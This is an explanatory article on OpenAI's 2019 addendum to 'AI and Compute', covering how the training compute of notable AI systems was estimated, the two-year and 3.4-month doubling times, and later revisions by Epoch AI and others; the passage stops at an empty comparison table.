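# OpenAI's 2019 addendum to "AI and Compute": training compute before and after 2012

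## What the addendum said and what it was added to

In November 2019, the AI company OpenAI reported that the amount of computation used to train notable AI systems doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, and about every 3.4 months from 2012 onwards. It published this finding in an addendum of a few paragraphs with charts at the end of *AI and compute*, a 2018 blog post that had covered only the years since 2012.

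Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez wrote the post in May 2018. Hernandez and Brown (2020) credit the addendum to Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Both texts are now on the same web page, which makes them easy to confuse, but the fast rate comes from the post. The addendum covers the half-century before that rate began, which gives a reason to regard it as unusual.

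### Terms and units

The systems in both texts are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. During training, the program works through an example, measures its error, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. These steps consist of additions and multiplications. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a model's final training run, excluding earlier experiments.

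A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication. Floating point is strictly one way of storing numbers, but OpenAI counts every add or multiply as one operation whatever the numerical precision, and concedes that this makes "FLOP" a slight misnomer. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means a speed, operations per second. Chip makers advertise speeds, but training compute is an amount, so OpenAI uses a unit that multiplies speed by time, much as a kilowatt-hour multiplies power by time. A petaflop/s-day (pfs-day) is 10^15 operations per second for one day (86,400 seconds), or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP, which OpenAI rounds to 10^20.

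Doubling time is the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is T months, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) over t months. A doubling time of 24 months means growth of about 1.4 times a year, and one of 3.4 months means about 11.5 times a year. The usual comparison is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) note in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that people often simplify the law to a claim about computing performance, which is the sense relevant here.

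### The 2018 post

Amodei and Hernandez plotted 15 systems. The earliest was AlexNet, the image classifier whose success in a 2012 competition set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. The latest were AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind programs that learned the board game Go by playing against themselves. Amodei and Hernandez included a system only if it was fairly well known, used a lot of compute for its time, and came with enough published detail to estimate that compute. The trend therefore describes prominent, compute-heavy results and provides little information about the typical research project.

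OpenAI aimed to make its estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. They start with AlexNet, at about 0.006 pfs-days. Two other image classifiers, VGG (from 2014) and Xception, took about 0.1 and 5, and Google's Neural Machine Translation system took about 79. The points scatter a good deal around the line. For example, DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing program, came after AlexNet but used roughly a two-hundredth of its compute.

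Training compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which is consistent with the 3.4-month doubling time. A rise of that size takes a little over 18 doublings (2^18 is about 262,000), or about 62 months, and AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017, about five years after AlexNet appeared in the autumn of 2012. An early news report, Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018), gave the 300,000-fold figure for AlphaZero, but OpenAI's heading names AlphaGo Zero. According to Hernandez and Brown, the post's estimate for AlphaZero was 4.4 times lower.

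Why did compute rise so fast? Amodei and Hernandez gave some of the credit to hardware: graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many multiplications at once, and later chips built specially for neural networks, such as Google's TPUs. They gave more of it to researchers, who kept finding ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Their account goes in stages:

- Before 2012, few people used GPUs for machine learning at all.
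- From 2012 to 2014 most results came from one to eight GPUs, for a total of 0.001 to 0.1 pfs-days.
- From 2014 to 2016 the large runs used 10 to 100 faster GPUs and reached 0.1 to 10 pfs-days. Splitting the training examples among still more chips brought diminishing returns.
- In 2016 and 2017 new methods loosened that limit. Researchers processed examples in much larger batches, or trained thousands of candidate networks in search of a good design, and they had TPUs and faster connections between chips.

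A rough division of the 300,000-fold increase supports this emphasis. Hernandez and Brown split the trend into a part due to Moore's law and a part due to spending and parallel computing. By OpenAI's figure, Moore's law alone would have given a 7-fold rise over the period, which leaves a factor of about 43,000 for the rest. That factor is lower if GPUs and TPUs improved faster than Moore's law, but no plausible correction makes it small. Hernandez and Brown reasonably do not try to separate spending from parallelism, since a researcher who wants results quickly needs both the money for a thousand chips and an algorithm that can use them all efficiently.

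Amodei and Hernandez thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would not continue in the short term. They expected cost to eventually limit the number of chips, and physics to limit the efficiency of each one. But the largest runs then used hardware with a purchase price in the single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so they judged the absolute limits to be far off. The gap was large in dollars, but the trend would have closed it fairly quickly. If compute grew 11.5-fold a year and hardware improved 1.4-fold a year, a $5 million run would reach $1 trillion in about six years. The post's forecast of "several more years" fits within that span, but only narrowly.

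### The addendum

The 2018 post had only one sentence on the time before 2012, and its chart began with AlexNet, so readers could not tell whether a 3.4-month doubling was new or had always been normal in AI research. Sastry, Clark, Brockman and Sutskever extended the chart back to the perceptron, an early neural network that they date to 1959. Sevilla and colleagues count ten added papers, but the chart has eleven new labels. They include NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text, the backgammon program TD-Gammon, and LeNet-5, which read handwritten digits.

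With these points added, OpenAI described two eras. From 1959 to 2012, training compute doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. In the modern era, from 2012 on, it grew far faster than the hardware trend. OpenAI also thought that the booms and busts of AI funding had little effect on compute growth. Doubling every two years for 53 years multiplies compute by about 100 million, and the modern rate produces the same growth in seven and a half years.

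Sastry and the other authors briefly suggested that the trend was "probably due to a combination" of how much compute it was possible to use for those results and how willing people were to spend on scaling up experiments. This fits the stages in the 2018 post. As long as researchers trained on roughly the machines they had, compute per result could grow only as fast as the machines improved. It could grow faster once researchers were able and willing to use many chips for a single run. The explanation is reasonable, but the chart does not test it. A chart of compute against date can show that the slope changed and roughly when. It contains no data on budgets or on how many chips an algorithm could use, so it cannot separate the two causes from each other or from a third.

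The addendum says it is difficult to draw a strong conclusion from "this data alone", and its older estimates are meant only to be of the right order of magnitude. It calls the future very uncertain but adds that it is hard to be confident the rapid growth will stop. Growth did continue, though more slowly. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommends summarizing the recent trend as growth of 4 to 5 times a year.

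The addendum suggested that policymakers consider increasing funding for academic AI research, because some types of AI research were becoming more computationally intensive and therefore more expensive. OpenAI had already argued for such funding in testimony to the US Congress that year. It had also proposed to NIST, the US standards agency, dedicated computing clusters where universities and companies could together benchmark AI systems and assess their safety. Hernandez and Brown later restated the advice as a call to fund compute resources for academia, which is narrower than the addendum's wording but close to its reasoning.

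That reasoning is stronger than the addendum makes it look. If the compute behind a headline result grows 11.5-fold a year while the price of an operation falls only at the rate of Moore's law, the cost of keeping up rises about eightfold a year, and no university budget grows that fast. But the argument applies only to research that has to keep up. An appendix to the 2018 post lists important results that needed little compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The transformer took 0.089 pfs-days, less than VGG had used three years earlier. The phrase "some types of AI research" is therefore as broad as the evidence supports.

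### The change from 3.5 to 3.4 months

Early accounts of the 2018 post give different numbers from its present text. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, preserves the original wording on its page *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*.

| | Text of May 2018 | Present text |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of training compute | 3.5 months | 3.4 months |
| Doubling time under Moore's law | 18 months | 2 years |
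| Growth under Moore's law since 2012 | 12-fold | 7-fold |
| Moore's law doubling time divided by that of training compute | 5.1 | 7.1 |

The first change is a matter of rounding and did not alter the estimate of AI's own growth. The caption of the original chart, which AI Impacts also reproduces, gives the doubling time of the fitted line as 3.43 months, which is 3.4 to the nearest tenth and 3.5 to the nearest half.

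The second change, from an 18-month to a two-year doubling time for Moore's law, has more effect. It made growth in the modern era look about seven times as fast as Moore's law instead of about five, with no new evidence about the modern era. Eighteen months is a popular version of the law, and two years is the more usual figure for transistor counts. OpenAI had some justification for the change, since the older systems in the addendum also showed a doubling time of about two years. The growth figures in the third row are approximate in both versions. Over the 62 months that the 300,000-fold rise takes, Moore's law gives about 11-fold growth with the 18-month figure or 6-fold with the two-year figure. OpenAI's figures of 12 and 7 correspond to a slightly longer period, perhaps because OpenAI counted up to the post's publication.

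OpenAI marked the revision as a correction. In a copy of its blog feed, a footnote marker labelled "correction" directly follows the two doubling times. OpenAI made the change after 17 May 2018, when Synced reported 3.5 and 18 months, and the new figures were circulating by 11 November 2019. OpenAI most likely made the change when it published the addendum, whose chart shows a line for a 3.4-month doubling time beside one for a two-year doubling time.

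### Early reception

The November date comes from Hao's (2019) article in MIT Technology Review, *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times*, which brought the addendum to a wider public. The "seven times" is 24 months divided by 3.4. Hao mistakenly wrote that the doubling time was "more than seven times the previous rate", when it had become seven times shorter. The number of doublings per year rose sevenfold, from one half to about three and a half. Because doublings compound, the annual growth rate of compute rose by much more than that, from about 40 per cent in the first era to more than 1,000 per cent in the modern era.

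Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, an annual compilation of statistics on AI, gave the two eras a page each. It repeated the two doubling times and the 300,000-fold rise, and credited OpenAI with identifying a "structural break". That phrase is the Index's own and is stronger than the addendum's wording. In statistics, a structural break is a change in the parameters of a fitted model, and analysts normally test for one before reporting it. OpenAI reported no such test and had identified the two eras by looking at the chart. The Index's summary also left out OpenAI's warning about the data.

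## How the compute of older systems was estimated

OpenAI's warning about the older data follows from how it estimated the systems' training compute. Researchers rarely report this figure, so OpenAI had to work it out from details they do report. It had two methods, one based on information such as the size of the network and the other on information such as the number of days it trained. OpenAI used both in 2018 and again in 2019 for the older systems.

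### Counting operations

The more accurate method follows the arithmetic of training. For each example, the network multiplies its inputs by its adjustable numbers and adds up the results. A multiplication followed by an addition is called a multiply-add and counts as two operations. This first stage, the forward pass, produces the network's answer. The backward pass then works out how much each adjustable number contributed to the error. It costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because each layer has to compute one set of corrections for its own numbers and another to hand back to the layer before it. Training on an example therefore costs about three times as much as answering it:

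training compute = multiply-adds per example × 2 × 3 × number of examples × passes through the data

AlexNet needed about 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image for a forward pass, and it was trained on 1.2 million images for 90 epochs. Counting two operations per multiply-add and tripling the total to include the backward pass gives a little under 5 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI reports 4.7 × 10^17, or 0.0054 pfs-days.

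### Timing the hardware

If a paper describes the network too vaguely for a count, the machines offer another route:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. It is always below 100 per cent, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. OpenAI usually assumed 33 per cent for GPUs and 17 per cent for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. It based both figures on its own experience and replaced them when it knew more about a particular run.

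AlexNet's authors trained it for five to six days on two GPUs, each with a theoretical speed of 1.58 × 10^12 operations per second. At 33 per cent utilisation, 5.5 days of this comes to 0.0058 pfs-days, within about 7 per cent of the operation count. OpenAI published both figures for four other systems as well:

| System | Operation count (pfs-days) | Hardware estimate (pfs-days) | Hardware estimate divided by count |
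|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.1 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.1 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 | 1.4 |

The VGG estimates are closer to each other than the published figures suggest, because the inputs OpenAI lists for the hardware estimate multiply to 0.10, not the reported 0.12. OpenAI's stated aim of being accurate to within a factor of two or three therefore seems safe, even cautious, for well-documented systems.

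OpenAI's compute estimate for Google's Neural Machine Translation system, one of the highest points on the 2018 chart, is uncertain. OpenAI knew the hardware and training time of a research version but wanted the figure for the production version, which used 100 to 1,000 times more data and went through it once instead of ten times. That implies 10 to 100 times more compute. OpenAI used the geometric mean, about 32, so if the true multiplier was at either end of the range, this step alone makes the estimate wrong by a factor of about three.

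### LeNet-5 worked both ways

The addendum contains no worked examples for the older systems, so the calculation below is a reconstruction, not OpenAI's own. It uses LeNet-5, a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits, because *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) gives enough detail for both methods.

LeNet-5 had 345,308 connections, and each takes roughly one multiply-add per image. LeCun and colleagues trained it on 60,000 images in 20 passes. The operation count is therefore:

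345,308 × 2 × 3 × 60,000 × 20 ≈ 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP, or 2.9 × 10^-8 pfs-days

The count can be checked against a remark elsewhere in the paper that a competing classifier needed 650,000 multiply-adds per digit, about 60 per cent more than LeNet-5. On that basis, LeNet-5 would need about 400,000, which raises the total to 2.9 × 10^12. Epoch AI lists 2.8 × 10^12 in its table of AI models and their training hardware. The count thus seems reliable to within about 20 per cent.

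For the hardware estimate, LeCun and colleagues report two to three days of processor time on a single 200 MHz R10000 chip in a Silicon Graphics Origin 2000 server. According to the manufacturer's product brief, MIPS Technologies' *R10000 Microprocessor*, the chip could execute two floating-point instructions per clock cycle, which makes 400 million a second. The supercomputer ranking's entry for a 128-processor machine of the same model, TOP500's *ORIGIN 2000*, implies the same rate of two per cycle. With OpenAI's 17 per cent for CPUs:

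1 chip × 4 × 10^8 per second × 2.5 days × 0.17 ≈ 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP, or 1.7 × 10^-7 pfs-days

This is six times the operation count. The gap could be as large as twelvefold, because LeCun and colleagues report that "10–20 passes" took two to three days, and assuming ten passes would halve the operation count.

The discrepancy probably comes from the 17 per cent utilisation figure, since the chip's speed is well documented. For the two methods to agree on 20 passes, utilisation would have to be about 3 per cent. That is plausible for the time, because LeCun and colleagues wrote their software in their own dialect of the programming language Lisp, and small networks are hard to run efficiently. Utilisation could also vary a great deal on one machine. TOP500 lists the 128-processor Origin at 39 per cent of its theoretical speed on a standard benchmark in November 1997 and at 81 per cent in June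 1998, with the same theoretical speed both times.

The addendum's wider margin of error for systems before 2012, an order of magnitude, therefore looks about right. OpenAI attributed it to the variety of old computer designs and to the many papers that left out details of their computing set-up. Where it could, OpenAI avoided the utilisation problem by rebuilding the old networks in modern software and using a program to count the operations. Epoch AI also prefers counting for the same reason, according to its method notes on Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. It now labels each estimate as accurate to within a factor of about 3, 10 or 30, and OpenAI's two margins roughly match the first two.

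### Eleven systems and one slope

The older part of the addendum's chart has eleven labels:

- the perceptron
- NETtalk
- ALVINN, which learned to steer a vehicle
- TD-Gammon
- a recurrent neural network (RNN) for speech, a type of network that processes a sequence step by step
- LeNet-5
- a BiLSTM for speech, a recurrent network that reads the sequence in both directions
- deep belief nets, which learn one layer at a time
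- evolving LSTMs, recurrent networks whose design comes from simulated evolution
- a simple layered network that broke the record on MNIST, the set of digit images that LeCun and colleagues had assembled for LeNet-5
- a system that reached human performance on MNIST and on NORB, a set of object photographs

The count of ten papers by Sevilla and colleagues would fit if two of these labels came from the same paper.

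Errors in these estimates would change the two-year doubling time surprisingly little, because the data span 53 years. Doubling every two years over that period makes 26.5 doublings, and a factor of ten is only 3.3 doublings. If the estimate at one end of the line is wrong by a factor of ten, the true number of doublings is 23.2 or 29.8, and the doubling time is about 2.3 or 1.8 years. Tenfold errors at both ends, in opposite directions, would give 2.7 or 1.6 years.

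The choice of systems matters more, because the compute used by systems from the same year can differ by much more than a factor of ten. Epoch AI lists a perceptron from March 1960 at 7.2 × 10^8 FLOP and ADALINE, a Stanford network from June of that year, at 6.6 × 10^3 FLOP. A straight line to AlexNet has a doubling time of about 21 months if it starts at the perceptron and about 14 months if it starts at ADALINE. The choice of perceptron also matters, since Epoch AI's figure for the 1957 Mark I is a thousand times lower than its figure for the 1960 perceptron. The earliest point has an unusually large influence on a fitted line, and in the addendum that point is far from all the others.

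The choice of which systems to include also matters near 2012. Epoch AI's table includes two language models from June 2007, trained on 400 and 1,500 processors. They were statistical models built from counts of word sequences, not neural networks, and the larger used about three times as much compute as AlexNet did five years later. Including them in the chart would make the change in 2012 look less tidy. OpenAI had reason to leave them out if it wanted to follow neural networks, but they show that some groups could already run very large training jobs before the modern era. The two-year doubling time has held up fairly well, since Sevilla and colleagues later found 21 months using 19 systems from before 2010. It is an average for well-known learning systems over half a century, and gives little information about how growth varied within that period.

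### Did AI winters matter?

The addendum's claim that booms and busts in funding had little effect on compute depends on this path. The busts are known as AI winters, periods when funding and interest fell after AI failed to meet expectations. Historians usually place one in the mid-1970s and another from the late 1980s into the early 1990s.

There is some evidence that training compute kept growing through the later winter. Epoch AI estimates that it rose about 640-fold between NETtalk in 1987 and TD-Gammon in 1992. But that winter hit expert systems hardest. These programs apply rules written by human specialists and aren't trained in this sense, so they have no training compute to plot. OpenAI says in a footnote that it left expert systems out and that they had attracted substantial investment. The chart therefore omits the part of the field where the money had gone, and it shows neural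 networks at a time when interest in them was reviving.

The chart provides no evidence about the AI winter of the 1970s. It has no labeled systems in the 28 years between the perceptron and NETtalk, and a line drawn across that gap would look smooth whatever happened in between.

Epoch AI's table partly fills the gap between the perceptron of March 1960 and NETtalk in June 1987. It lists 20 systems from that period, ten of them with compute estimates, and none of the ten exceeds the perceptron. The closest is a 1986 demonstration of back-propagation, now the standard method for the backward pass, at 6.7 × 10^8 FLOP. NETtalk reached 2.8 × 10^10 FLOP, about 39 times the perceptron's figure. Doubling every two years would have increased compute about 12,000-fold over those 27 years. From NETtalk to AlexNet, by contrast, compute grew about 17-million-fold in 25 years, doubling roughly every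 13 months. Compute may not have stayed flat before NETtalk, because one of the ten systems without estimates could have been large.

The addendum recommends an independent account of the same pattern, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998). Its section "False Start" covers the machines that AI researchers actually had. Moravec writes that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, while the power available to AI programs "barely budged from 1 MIPS" (one million instructions per second).

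Moravec's explanation for why AI researchers' computing power stayed near 1 MIPS until about 1990 is that they used progress in hardware to buy cheaper computers instead of faster ones. In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day, such as the IBM 704, which delivered a good fraction of 1 MIPS. In the 1960s they had medium-sized machines that cost a few million dollars and had about the same power. Military support fell sharply around the end of the Vietnam War, and for most of the 1970s laboratories had to use ageing PDP-10s, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but more groups shared it, and many bought a $100,000 VAX that provided 1 MIPS. Later in the decade a typical workstation provided the same for $10,000, and by 1990 a $1,000 personal computer did too. Researchers then had no cheaper machine worth buying, so the power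 they used began to rise. Moravec gives 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, slightly faster than a doubling every year.

Computer chess was the main visible exception. Manufacturers lent their best machines to it because it brought them so much publicity, so faster hardware was available for projects that someone would fund. Moravec attributes the standstill elsewhere mainly to a lack of money, and partly to habit and a belief that the early machines should have been enough.

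This account supported Moravec's argument that computers would match the human brain by the 2020s, since three decades of research with little computing power helped explain why AI had achieved so little by 1998. His figures also measure the speed of computers, while training compute depends on how long they run as well. At one operation per instruction, which is generous for the period, a 1-MIPS computer could do the 1960 perceptron's training in 12 minutes and NETtalk's in about eight hours, so longer running time alone could explain the whole increase in training compute between the two systems.

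Still, Moravec's dates fit Epoch AI's figures closely, and neither fits steady growth in line with Moore's law. OpenAI is right in a narrow sense, because the estimates show no separate dip for each AI winter and little growth in the good years before 1987. But if Moravec is right about the cause, tight budgets did hold compute down, for decades at a time. The two-year doubling time is then an average of a long period with little growth and a shorter one in which compute was already doubling about once a year well before AlexNet.

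## How later datasets revised the two growth rates

The addendum's two-year doubling time for 1959 to 2012 has needed little revision, but the 3.4-month doubling time from the 2018 post no longer fitted the largest new systems by the time the addendum appeared.

### An apparent stall after AlphaGo Zero

Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, gave the first clear sign that growth had slowed, by adding seven newer systems to OpenAI's 2018 chart. The one that used the most compute was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in May 2020, but it used only about 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero had in October 2017. Lyzhov counted about ten doublings of the largest training run between 2015 and 2018, and less than one between 2018 and 2021. A system on OpenAI's trend line would by then have needed about 100 times GPT-3's compute. Lyzhov estimated that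 such a run would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion, compared with perhaps $5 million to $12 million for GPT-3.

Lyzhov was right that the 3.4-month doubling had ended, but compute for the largest training runs kept growing at a slower rate. Growth appears to stall only when measured from AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than almost any other system of its time. Google's Neural Machine Translation system, from September 2016, is a less extreme starting point. By the estimates in Epoch AI's list of notable models, compute rose 47-fold from that system to GPT-3, doubling about every eight months. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, it rose another 68-fold, doubling every five and a half months.

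### A larger dataset

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems from 1952 to 2022, compared with 26 in OpenAI's two charts combined. Their paper is the basis for most later work, including that of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that now treats the paper as its own. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results, advance the state of the art and be notable in some way, for example through more than 1,000 citations, historical importance or use in a well-known product. These rules are hard to apply to recent work, so the researchers used their own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards. Unlike OpenAI, they did not require a system to have used a lot of compute for its time, but they dropped a handful that had used exceptionally little.

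They estimated compute with OpenAI's two methods and then made a log-linear fit, which means drawing the best straight line through the logarithm of compute against date. The slope of the line is in orders of magnitude per year, and converts to a doubling time like this:

doubling time in months = 12 × 0.301 / slope

The 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. A slope of 0.17, for example, gives about 21 months.

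They estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap. In each of 1,000 rounds, they drew a random sample of the same size from their data, allowing repeats, and multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between one half and two to allow for errors in the estimates. They then fitted the line again. The middle 95 per cent of the results gave the interval.

An error of only a factor of two is optimistic for old systems. OpenAI had allowed a factor of ten, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its current database, allows a factor of three even for estimates it labels "confident". The intervals for the first era are therefore too narrow, but probably not by much, because systems from the same year can differ by far more than a factor of ten, as the perceptron and ADALINE do, and resampling already captures that scatter. A bias would be more serious. If the estimates for the oldest systems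 were all wrong in the same direction, the slope would be wrong too, and modelling the errors as independent and random would not reveal it.

For 1952 to 2010, the fit gives a doubling time of 21.3 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 17 to 29 months. (The paper's abstract rounds this to 20 months, and its conclusion gives 18.) The addendum's figure of two years is well inside the interval. The interval also includes 18 months, the popular version of Moore's law, so we can't tell from the data which version AI followed. The sample is also small, with 19 systems over 58 years. Sevilla and colleagues expect that a larger sample would lengthen the doubling time slightly, because obscure low-budget papers are easier to find for recent decades than for early ones.

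### Why 5.7 months and not 3.4

Data on 91 systems from 2012 to 2022 give an estimated doubling time of 5.7 months, with an interval of 4.9 to 6.7 months. OpenAI's estimate of 3.4 months is well outside that interval. Over ten years, compute grows by a factor of about 2 million if it doubles every 5.7 months, and about 40 billion if it doubles every 3.4 months.

Sevilla and colleagues repeated the fit for OpenAI's own period, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017. With 31 systems, about twice as many as OpenAI had, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months. OpenAI had therefore measured its period about right, and the larger sample does not explain the difference between 3.4 and 5.7 months. But the interval around the new estimate runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes both figures. Five years of widely scattered data were not enough to determine the rate precisely,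 and OpenAI published its figure without an interval.

Sevilla and colleagues consider two explanations. In the simpler one, a single trend slowed down. The doubling time of training compute rose from 3.7 months before AlphaZero to 4.5 months for the 62 systems after it.

The combined period has a doubling time of 5.7 months, longer than the 3.7 and 4.5 months of its two parts, because the two fitted lines do not meet. The earlier line ends at about 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, and the later one starts in the same month at about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, some 20 times lower. Slower growth alone would not cause such a drop, so the mix of systems seems to have changed.

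The other explanation is that OpenAI's trend line began with ordinary systems and ended with a few very large ones, which made it steeper. Starting with DeepMind's first AlphaGo in late 2015, large companies spent far more on some projects than earlier trends would have suggested. Sevilla and colleagues call the resulting systems large-scale models and estimate that their training compute started two to three orders of magnitude above the rest. Training compute for the other systems grew at a nearly constant rate, doubling every 4.5 months before AlphaZero and every 4.2 months after it. For the large-scale models, it doubled every 3.0 months up to AlphaZero and every 8.7 months afterwards.

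Doubling every 5.7 months for five years multiplies training compute by about 1,500. A single additional jump of about 200-fold brings the total to OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase, and a jump of that size is within the gap that Sevilla and colleagues found between the two groups.

They prefer this explanation partly because a single trend failed to predict what happened after 2017, as Lyzhov had found, and partly because the budgets were so unusual, with a rough estimate of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero. The explanation also fits the drop between the two lines better. Its weakness is that they first picked out the large-scale models by eye and then chose a numerical threshold to match. Other thresholds gave similar results, but they say they are "not confident in the distinction", and Epoch AI later stopped using it.

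The estimated growth rates also depend heavily on a few game-playing programs, the least regular part of the data. Training compute doubled every 6.0 months for vision systems from 2009 to 2022 and every 4.8 months for language systems, but Sevilla and colleagues found no consistent trend for games.

Estimates of AlphaGo Zero's training compute now differ by a factor of about 200. OpenAI's 300,000-fold rise implies about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, but Epoch AI's list now gives 6.5 × 10^20. The list gives no reason for the change. The new figure may count only the updates to the network and leave out the games that the program played against itself, which took most of the compute. With the new figure, compute rose only about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 5.8 months.

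For a few years, the projects that used the most compute did grow about as fast as OpenAI reported, so the 3.4-month doubling time is not just the result of one bad data point. From AlexNet to Google's translation system, neither of which is a game-playing program, compute rose about 14,000-fold in four years, doubling every 3.5 months. The estimate for the translation system could be wrong by a factor of about three, which would put the doubling time between 3.1 and 4.0 months.

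### When the fast growth began

OpenAI dated the modern era from 2012, the year of AlexNet. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010. They point out that AlexNet was not the first system with any of the features that made it famous:

- Researchers had proposed GPUs for machine learning by 2005 and trained image-recognition networks on them by 2006. In 2009, others used GPUs for a network with 100 million adjustable numbers.
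- By 2010, some networks had up to nine hidden layers (the layers between input and output). AlexNet had eight by the same count.
- Neural networks had already beaten the best earlier results on handwritten digits, on a standard language task and in a traffic-sign competition.
- Speech recognition researchers came round to deep networks between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet won its competition that autumn.

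The compute estimates also show no jump at AlexNet. Epoch AI lists a Google network from July 2012, which learned visual features from unlabelled images, at 6.0 × 10^17 FLOP. That is slightly more than AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17.

The choice of year makes little difference to either rate. If the modern era starts in 2010 instead of 2012, its doubling time is 5.6 months instead of 5.7. Extending the first era to the end of 2011 changes its doubling time from 21.3 months to 19.6. The choice matters more for explaining the change, because a break in 2012 suggests that AlexNet set off the faster growth, while a break in 2010 suggests that AlexNet was part of growth already under way.

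There may not have been a sharp break. Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 as the dividing year based on the history of the field, and did not test the date statistically. Training compute was already doubling about every 13 months between NETtalk in 1987 and AlexNet, so growth may have sped up in stages. Epoch AI's 2024 update also raises the possibility that growth accelerated smoothly over the longer history. Its tests cover only data from 2010 onwards, and they do not favour an accelerating curve over steady exponential growth in that period.

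### Growth since 2018

Epoch AI had three times as many compute estimates for that update as in 2022. The training compute of notable models, chosen by rules much like the earlier ones, grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024 (90 per cent interval: 3.7 to 4.6). It doubled every 5.9 months, almost the same rate as before.

Epoch AI also replaced the large-scale group with a simpler definition of the frontier, which counts a model if it was among the ten largest by training compute when its developer released it. The training compute of frontier models grew 5.3-fold a year over the whole period, but a line with a bend fitted the data better than a straight line in every bootstrap sample. The best-fitting bend was around the start of 2018, after which compute grew 4.2-fold a year.

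Epoch AI left AlphaGo Zero and the related program AlphaGo Master out of this calculation. Including them lowers the estimated growth after the bend to 3.3-fold a year, because they raise the line just before 2018, making later growth look slower. AlphaGo Zero also affected two earlier results. It made growth look faster in OpenAI's data, where it came near the end, and slower in Lyzhov's comparison, where it came at the start.

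Epoch AI tentatively explains the frontier's slowdown by suggesting that before 2018 researchers were catching up with existing hardware. Their experiments were small compared with the computing power available, so they could scale up quickly with modest clusters of GPUs. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which take longer to build. This agrees with the account in OpenAI's 2018 post. Language models later went through a similar phase, which gives the explanation some support. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, nearly as fast as OpenAI's original trend. But growth among the ten largest slowed to about 5-fold a year around mid-2020, once they had caught up with the largest systems of any kind.

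Epoch AI checked its recommended range of 4- to 5-fold growth a year against two models released after GPT-3. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at those rates gives a largest model of 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, and 4 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra was released. Epoch AI estimates that the two models used 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling would have predicted about 14 times GPT-4's estimated compute. The check is limited evidence for the range because Epoch AI had fitted its growth rates to data that included both models. With only data from before GPT-3, it would have had to choose between 3-fold and 7-fold growth a year.

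The latest figure is similar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, gives training compute growth of 5-fold a year (90 per cent interval 4- to 6-fold) for frontier language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. For notable models of all kinds since 2010, the headline of Epoch AI's current list gives 4.4-fold a year, while its results table gives 4.7-fold.

These figures describe the models with the most training compute, which are no longer always the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That is a doubling time of more than 19 months, about as slow as in the first era, while the largest training runs were growing 5-fold a year.

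Epoch AI's explanation is that developers replaced some pre-training with post-training. In pre-training, a language model learns from a huge body of text, and post-training then improves its reasoning and other skills. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. From about September 2024, new methods made extra post-training so effective that developers could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected this saving to be temporary and compute growth to resume. The saving may have lasted longer at Anthropic, since *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 FLOP.

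The definition of training compute is also becoming harder to apply. Developers can use a large model to write training examples for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute that went into the larger one. A similar question applies to AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, where the answer could change the total by a factor of 200.

### The estimates compared

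The table lists the main estimates in order of publication. Where a source reports only a doubling time or only a yearly growth factor, the other is calculated from it.

| Source | Period | Sample | Doubling time (months) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
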